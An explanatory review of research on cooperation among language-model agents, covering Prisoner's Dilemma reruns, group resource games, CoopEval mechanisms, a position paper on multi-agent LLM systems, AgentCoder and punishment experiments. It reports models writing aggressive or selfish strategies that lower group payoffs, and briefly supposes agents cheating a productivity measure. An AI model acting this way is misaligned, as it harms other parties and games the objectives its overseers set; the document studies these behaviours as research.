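The 2025 exception, ChatGPT-4o's Default prompt, did not recur in the newer models. Under that prompt, an aggressive strategy facing another aggressive one earned less than a cooperative strategy would have for seven of the new models, and the same amount for Qwen3-Max. The problem appeared instead under the Prose prompt, where aggression was a better reply to aggression than cooperation was for both Gemini models, DeepSeek and GLM. GLM's aggressive strategies earned 1.54 points against each other, while its cooperative ones earned 1.17 against them. The newer result is more worrying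 because Willis and colleagues had linked the danger to game-theoretic language, but most people who deploy an agent will describe their situation in ordinary words, as the Prose prompt does.

The warning about self-critique looks stronger than it did in 2025. Refine produced more aggressive endings than Default for all eight models, from both starts. However, a strategy labelled aggressive may not be very aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points per round against each other under Refine, compared with 1.00 under Default, because they cooperated much more. From a majority, 59% of the Refine runs and 12% of the Default runs ended all-aggressive, yet the average payoff in the final populations would be about 2.7 for both, assuming that neutral populations earn about as much as cooperative ones. Counting aggressive endings can therefore exaggerate the harm.

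Noise did more damage than in the original experiment. With noise and an aggressive majority, aggression finished clearly above 67% in eight of the 24 cases, reaching 80% for GLM's Prose strategies. From an equal start, Qwen3-Max's Default strategies ended aggressive in 44% of runs with noise, up from 1% without it. The Chinese models wrote separate strategies for the noisy game, so some of that increase may come from the particular strategies they wrote.

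Zúñiga Bolívar argues that a model's developer matters more than its country. Under the Default prompt from an equal start, aggressive endings ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek, and four of the six pairwise differences among the Chinese models were statistically significant. However, as in the 2025 experiment, a second set of strategies from the same model might have scored differently. When another model recoded about a tenth of the strategies, DeepSeek's figure rose from 9% to 13%, an increase half as large as the original gap between DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max.

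Some independent evidence suggests lasting differences between developers' models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in evolutionary tournaments that included standard algorithms, Gemini exploited overly cooperative opponents and retaliated, while OpenAI's models were more forgiving. The August rerun is the latest of its kind but predates the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

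### Groups of 64

The 2026 follow-up, which Luck did not co-author, used repeated games for groups of 4 and 64 players. In these games, a player who retaliates by defecting also hurts the players who cooperated.

In its public goods game, each player keeps a token or contributes it, and the contributions are multiplied and shared equally among all players. If three of six players contribute and the total is doubled, each contributor ends up with 1 token and each of the others with 2. In the second game, the whole group suffers a loss unless the players contribute enough. In the third, they draw on a common stock that can recover only if they limit what they take.

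The models wrote strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude. In an early version with six models, agents copied successful combinations of model and attitude, with a 10% chance of a random change, so the models competed with one another and an attitude that had disappeared could return. In groups of 64, a selfish combination ranked first in all 100 simulations of each game. In groups of 4, selfish strategies led in two games and collective ones in the common-stock game, though no combination reached the 75% share that counted as taking over.

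A later version used only Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. These are its results with 16 games per agent in each generation. The last row shows the final payoffs on a scale from the worst possible group outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

| | Public goods, 4 / 64 players | Shared loss, 4 / 64 players | Common stock, 4 / 64 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a collective attitude | 40% / 10% | 19% / 9% | 54% / 20% |
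| Group payoff achieved | 63% / 4% | 57% / 23% | 90% / 14% |

In February 2026, the researchers reported that newer models tended to produce worse collective outcomes than older ones when told to put individual gain first. That comparison is hard to interpret because the older models, such as Mistral 7B, were also less capable, and all three models in the later version are recent. The finding about large groups is better supported because it appeared in both versions and with different numbers of games per agent.

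Zúñiga Bolívar noticed the tension with the cooperative results of the Moran runs and left open whether the selection method or the population size explains it. The number of players in each game probably explains much of it, because the follow-up's results worsened sharply between groups of 4 and 64. A model's behavior in one game is also a poor guide to its behavior in another. GPT-5.4 Mini had some of the lowest rates of aggressive endings in the two-player reruns, but its selfish strategies made up 66% of the final population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 79% in the shared-loss game.

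### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

*CoopEval* tested mechanisms for restoring cooperation among models that defect when they play only once. The researchers told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and added one of several mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under mediation, players could let a mediator, whose plan was public, choose their move. Under contracts, they agreed on payments that depended on each player's move, much like the reward-sharing contracts in Luck's earlier work. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

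In the table, 0 means universal defection and 1 means universal cooperation. The second column shows the result of a further calculation in which models that earned more took up a growing share of the population.

| Mechanism | Average payoff in an even mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

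Contracts and mediators worked better than repetition in the even mix, but selection almost eliminated the difference. As weaker players such as GPT-4o became less common, the other models met cooperative partners more often. This agrees with the Moran runs, in which competition usually favoured cooperation between players who met repeatedly. Without a mechanism, selection made the outcome worse. The researchers also proved that all three mechanisms can make cooperation the rational choice, but that universal defection remains stable under each of them. A population that starts out mostly defecting may therefore keep defecting.

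Repeated play worked much less well when partners changed. When players faced someone new each round and could see only that partner's past moves, the average payoff fell to 0.32. Seeing the records of the partner's earlier partners should in theory help players tell justified punishment from selfish defection, but adding those records lowered the average payoff to 0.23. Players in the 2025 experiment always faced the same opponent for 1,000 rounds, so its results may be too optimistic for agents that mostly deal with strangers.

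## May 2025: the argument that language-model systems neglect multi-agent research

Four months after the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, Luck and seven co-authors from Oxford and King's College London argued in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) that many systems described as "multi-agent" use the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its substance. In these systems, several LLMs, each with its own role, share a task such as writing software. The researchers fear that newcomers will waste time on problems that multi-agent research, which goes back to the 1980s, has already addressed.

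La Malfa and colleagues presented the paper in the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2025. The paper supports its argument with examples and three literature surveys, and contains no experiments.

### Scripted cooperation

Multi-agent researchers commonly define an intelligent agent as reactive, proactive and social. A reactive agent responds to changes around it, and a proactive one takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. A social agent can cooperate, compete and negotiate, which requires some understanding of what other agents want.

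La Malfa and colleagues accept that LLMs are reactive and proactive, but not that they are social. Developers train each model in isolation to answer users' requests. Cooperation is added later, through prompts that assign roles or through an orchestrator, a program that decides which model acts next and what information it receives. Some of these systems amount to a majority vote among independent answers.

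As evidence, La Malfa and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues that traced 37% of failures in multi-agent language-model systems to misalignment between agents or poor coordination. Most failures had other causes, though, and the figure doesn't show that a different kind of training would help. La Malfa and colleagues also cite tests in which models misjudged what others believed or intended. Many of those tests date from 2023, and the paper acknowledges strong evidence to the contrary.

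They propose including cooperation and competition in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, so that models learn from how others respond to them. They consider fine-tuning alone insufficient but do not test this. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment fits this claim poorly, since ordinary chat models wrote strategies that cooperated and retaliated sensibly. However, writing a strategy for a famous game takes less social skill than negotiating with a stranger.

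### Environments built around language models

An agent's environment is whatever it perceives and acts on. Researchers classify environments by how much agents can observe, how predictable the effects of actions are, whether each state depends on earlier ones, whether change is continuous or happens in steps, and how much agents can alter. Researchers have traditionally assumed little about the agents, so that different kinds of program can share an environment.

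La Malfa and colleagues reviewed 112 papers on benchmarks and evaluations from 2023 to April 2025. Most of the environments were deterministic and changed in steps, and agents saw only part of them. The vast majority presented everything as text. Text suits LLMs, but it makes it harder for other kinds of agent to take part, and long histories can exceed what a model can process. Benchmarks tend to be simpler than working products, so the survey may exaggerate the problem.

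One example is Camel, a system in which two LLMs write prompts for each other. Its developers reported that the models sometimes swapped roles, repeated instructions or got stuck in endless exchanges. La Malfa and colleagues blame the reliance on free text. They recommend structured messages, environments that don't turn every image or sound into words, and memory stored outside the model. They would also pair LLMs with formal planners. The LLM would extract the task from a messy description, and the planner would produce a sequence of steps guaranteed to reach the goal.

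Their argument about determinism is weaker. They say that an environment containing LLMs can't be fully deterministic, because LLMs may respond differently to the same input. But a chessboard remains deterministic even if one player picks moves at random. The other player does face uncertainty, but multi-agent research has always had to deal with unpredictable opponents. Their practical concern is sounder, since an LLM may not respond as intended even to a safety mechanism that triggers reliably.

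### Timing and messages

Agents in the older research often act asynchronously, meaning each works at its own pace without waiting for a turn. Suppose one agent processes data that another produces at irregular intervals. New data may arrive before the first batch is finished, so the designer needs a queue or a signal for the sender to wait. These problems don't arise when an orchestrator makes the agents take turns, but email, chat and shared databases don't impose turns.

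La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that modelled or discussed asynchronous LLM agents, and for comparison they cite a public list of more than 1,400 papers on multi-agent LLM systems. Even AutoGen, an influential Microsoft framework that supports asynchronous calls, leaves developers to define them for each action and event. La Malfa and colleagues want frameworks to be asynchronous by default, and suggest modelling them with Petri nets, which are diagrams of events and their preconditions. Researchers can use these diagrams to check which states a system can reach.

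They also object to agents talking to one another in ordinary language, which is expensive and ambiguous. "A car is coming" could be a piece of information, a warning or a request to move. Older agent languages such as KQML label each message with its purpose. If one agent sends another a file and asks for a summary, the file should travel in a structured format and the request as an explicit query. (The paper is itself loose with terms here. It calls a statement with no intended effect "illocutionary", whereas the philosopher J. L. Austin used that word for what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or asking.)

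An obvious reply is that ordinary language works well enough and is getting cheaper. La Malfa and colleagues describe one method that cuts the use of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by 28% to 73%, but it needs intensive optimisation that has to be repeated for each new task. They prefer open standards for messages, identity and security. Later developments support this recommendation. In the keynote *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, co-author Wooldridge (2026) describes two standards as rapidly being adopted: MCP, which connects models to outside tools, and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents.

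### Emergence without measurement

A behaviour is emergent if a system shows it and the parts on their own do not. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in LLM systems and found that only a few defined a way to measure it. Park and colleagues built a well-known simulated town in which an instruction to one agent led others into complex behaviour, but they never defined emergence formally. In a later Minecraft simulation, the researchers let the agents run for a long time and reported what looked interesting. A capable model might have done many of these things without interacting with other agents.

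As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose a falsifiable definition of emergence tied to the agents' objectives. If agents have to maximise productivity, for example, one might find a way to cheat the measure, or an entirely new objective might appear. The researchers would treat these as different kinds of emergence, and would distinguish behaviour that the system's known rules explain from behaviour that requires new rules.

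They also give the best counterargument, which is that biologists and economists discovered flocking and market crashes by watching. Observation is a good way to find a phenomenon, but establishing that agents are coordinating also requires checking what happens without the interaction. The Moran simulations in Luck's January paper come closer to the proposed standard because they had a countable outcome that the payoffs from pairs of players roughly predicted.

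### AgentCoder as a test case

Luck had already co-authored a system of the kind being criticized. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides programming among three "agents". The programmer is an LLM that restates the task, chooses a method, outlines the solution and writes the code. The test designer, also an LLM, writes tests for ordinary cases, unusual cases and large inputs. It sees the task description but not the code, so that it won't repeat the programmer's mistakes. The test executor is a Python script that runs the code against the tests. If the code passes them all, the script returns it to the user. Otherwise it sends the error messages to the programmer, which tries again until the tests pass or it reaches the attempt limit.

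One task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A faulty program might compare only neighbouring entries. Given the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.2 and a threshold of 0.5, it would miss that 1.0 and 1.2 are close enough. The program would fail a test with that list, and the programmer would receive the error.

With GPT-4, AgentCoder solved 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and 91.8% in a similar set called MBPP. GPT-4 alone solved 67.6% and 68.3%. The abstract gives the previous best results as 90.2% and 78.9%, but the paper also reports 91.0% on HumanEval for a method called Reflexion and 87.7% on MBPP for MetaGPT, a system with five agents. AgentCoder's lead was therefore about five points on HumanEval and four on MBPP. It also used fewer tokens than MetaGPT, with 56,900 on HumanEval and 66,300 on MBPP, compared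 with 138,200 and 206,500.

These scores are now outdated. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small model, solved 89.1% of HumanEval problems with a single direct prompt.

Huang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to measure what each role contributed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Set-up | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer only | 61.0 | 47.9 |
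| Programmer and test designer | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Programmer and test executor | 64.6 | 69.3 |
| One LLM writes code and tests in the same conversation | 71.3 | 79.4 |
| All three roles | 79.9 | 89.9 |

On HumanEval, adding the designer or the executor alone gained three or four points, while adding both gained almost 19. The designer's tests are much more useful when the executor runs them, and without the designer, the executor had only the two or three tests that came with each problem. Separating the designer from the programmer also improved the tests, with 87.8% correct on HumanEval, compared with 61.0% when one LLM wrote the code and then the tests.

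### Agents or steps in a pipeline?

Luck and Jie Zhang co-wrote both the position paper and the AgentCoder paper. The position paper doesn't assess AgentCoder and only lists it among the 22 works on asynchronous agents. That classification is surprising because Huang and colleagues describe AgentCoder as following a fixed sequence of steps.

AgentCoder seems to be mostly a pipeline by the position paper's criteria, and Huang and colleagues call it a pipeline in the caption to their diagram. The programmer is reactive, since it revises its code in response to errors, but the prompt lays out its steps in advance. Neither LLM negotiates, has its own interests or needs to work out the other's goals. The executor makes no choices because it follows a fixed rule.

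AgentCoder does better on communication. Its parts exchange code, tests and error messages, which are far less ambiguous than conversation, and a conventional program checks the code. La Malfa and colleagues recommend much the same combination, so a system can evidently follow some of their engineering advice without containing social agents.

### Does a working pipeline need the theory?

The strongest objection to the position paper is that neglecting multi-agent research doesn't matter if the pipeline works. La Malfa and colleagues discuss this objection and note that developers such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI favour simple workflows and say nothing about training models to be social. AgentCoder supports the objection, since it outperformed competing systems with fewer agents and less conversation.

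Later evidence goes further and casts doubt on whether such systems need separate agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* compared workflows that call the same model in several roles with versions in which the model plays every role in one conversation. The best-performing workflow scored 91.6% on HumanEval with separate agents and 92.1% with one, while its estimated cost fell from 2.6 to 2.0 cents. Another workflow scored about two to four points lower with one agent on some mathematics and question-answering sets.

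AgentCoder had done worse with a single conversation, probably because the LLM could see its code while it wrote the tests. The 2026 paper's formal argument that one agent can replace several assumes that every role sees the shared history, so it doesn't cover a tester that must not see the code. AgentCoder needs two separate conversations, which a single model can provide without any social ability.

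Extra agents can also make results worse. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1. A workflow in which models debate their answers scored 9.67 points higher than the single agent on HumanEval but 1.96 points lower overall, and it used 1.39 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that beating a single query to a model does not establish collective intelligence.

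These results support the complaint about terminology but weaken the case for social training. If one model can play all the roles, "multi-agent" is a misleading label, but the system also doesn't need negotiation. This objection to social training holds when one owner controls every part and all the parts serve the same goal. Agents still need to negotiate when they belong to people with conflicting interests, as in the file-sharing networks of Luck's earlier papers, where nobody can impose an orchestrator.

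Published responses have been largely sympathetic. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, quote and agree with the position paper's warning about revisiting solved problems. They value ordinary language more than the paper does, because they think it makes agents far more flexible, but they share the concern about ambiguity. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), published a month after the position paper, also dismisses "agentic AI" as often a new name for an old subject. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, are more optimistic. They write that large models let agents coordinate more flexibly by exchanging meanings, where older systems exchanged low-level data. Wooldridge's keynote is also warmer than the paper, and cites Google DeepMind's co-Scientist as a system with exactly the structure that the field envisaged decades ago.

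### Punishment at the dinner table

The position paper does not discuss norms, a main subject of Luck's earlier research. The word "norm" appears only in the phrase "rather than the norm", about sequential calls, and the paper does not cover metanorms or punishment. It comes closest when it calls for communication standards that cover trust. Other researchers have connected norms with language-model agents.

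In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) cite work by Mahmoud, Luck and others on how norms collapse when too few agents enforce them. Their experiment recreates a 1992 model of punishment by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, using Llama 3 70B to make the agents' decisions. Eight agents dine in two groups of four and split the bill equally. Each can order a budget meal, which counts as cooperation, or a premium meal, which raises the others' share of the bill.

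The prompts assign one of four strategies. Easy-going cooperators never punish anyone. Cooperator-punishers punish those who order premium meals. Moralists do the same and also punish anyone who fails to punish, thereby enforcing a metanorm. Reluctant cooperators order premium meals until someone punishes them and cooperate from then on.

After each meal, an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and may copy that agent's strategy. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is how much more the other agent earned. This is 88% if the other agent earned 2 points more, 50% if they earned the same, and 12% if the other agent earned 2 points less.

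Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each, one for every combination of two starting groups and three punishment settings.

| Loss to the punished agent and cost to the punisher | Start with 2 reluctant cooperators | Start with 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the LLM | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
| 3 and 1 | Moralists and punishers coexist | Moralists take over |
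| 6 and 1 | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers coexist |

Explicit penalties drove out the reluctant cooperators in all four runs, as expected from the 1992 model. When the LLM had to choose the penalties itself, they were apparently too weak, so a designer who simply tells agents to punish one another may not get effective enforcement.

The evidence for metanorms is much weaker. Once nobody defects, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, and agents switch between them at random. Chance could therefore explain why moralists took over in two runs and not in the others. Every run also started with moralists, so there is no comparison without them. The agents followed their assigned strategies with 100% accuracy when ordering, and a formula determined which strategies spread, so the agents did not invent any norms.

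### Voting on a norm for a shared lake

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents more room to form their own norms. The study appeared at the AAMAS conference in 2026 and draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. LLM agents fish in a lake without being told how their payoffs depend on their actions. In each round, they decide how much effort to put into fishing, see how some of the others have fared, and may give up some of their payoff to punish another agent. They then propose rules in plain language and vote on which to adopt.

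After each round, the remaining stock *R* grows by *rR*(1 − *R/K*), where *K* is the lake's capacity and *r* is the growth rate. A half-full lake with a capacity of 100 gains 5 fish per round in the harsh setting, where *r* is 0.2, and 15 in the rich one, where it is 0.6. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so agents can end it by fishing too much or too little.

Seven models each played ten runs of up to 50 rounds per condition. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model and often reached round 50. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds, whether their initial instructions were selfish or altruistic. They settled early on cautious rules and kept them, while DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its own. Differences in the harsh setting were smaller, and only one pair of models differed significantly.

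Gupta and colleagues then removed voting, learning from others, or both, for three of the models. The average survival times were:

- 16.2 rounds with neither
- 17.6 with learning from others only
- 27.1 with voting only

The average across all versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for the full version with both. An explicit shared rule therefore seems to have helped more than copying successful neighbours. Copying may even have undermined the rule, since the agents that do best in the short run may be overfishing. The benefit depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds and the other two models averaged 32.3.

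This comparison did not vary punishment. Gupta and colleagues did show that cooperation declined faster after they switched punishment off, but the agents in that test followed hand-written rules, like those in Luck's norms papers.
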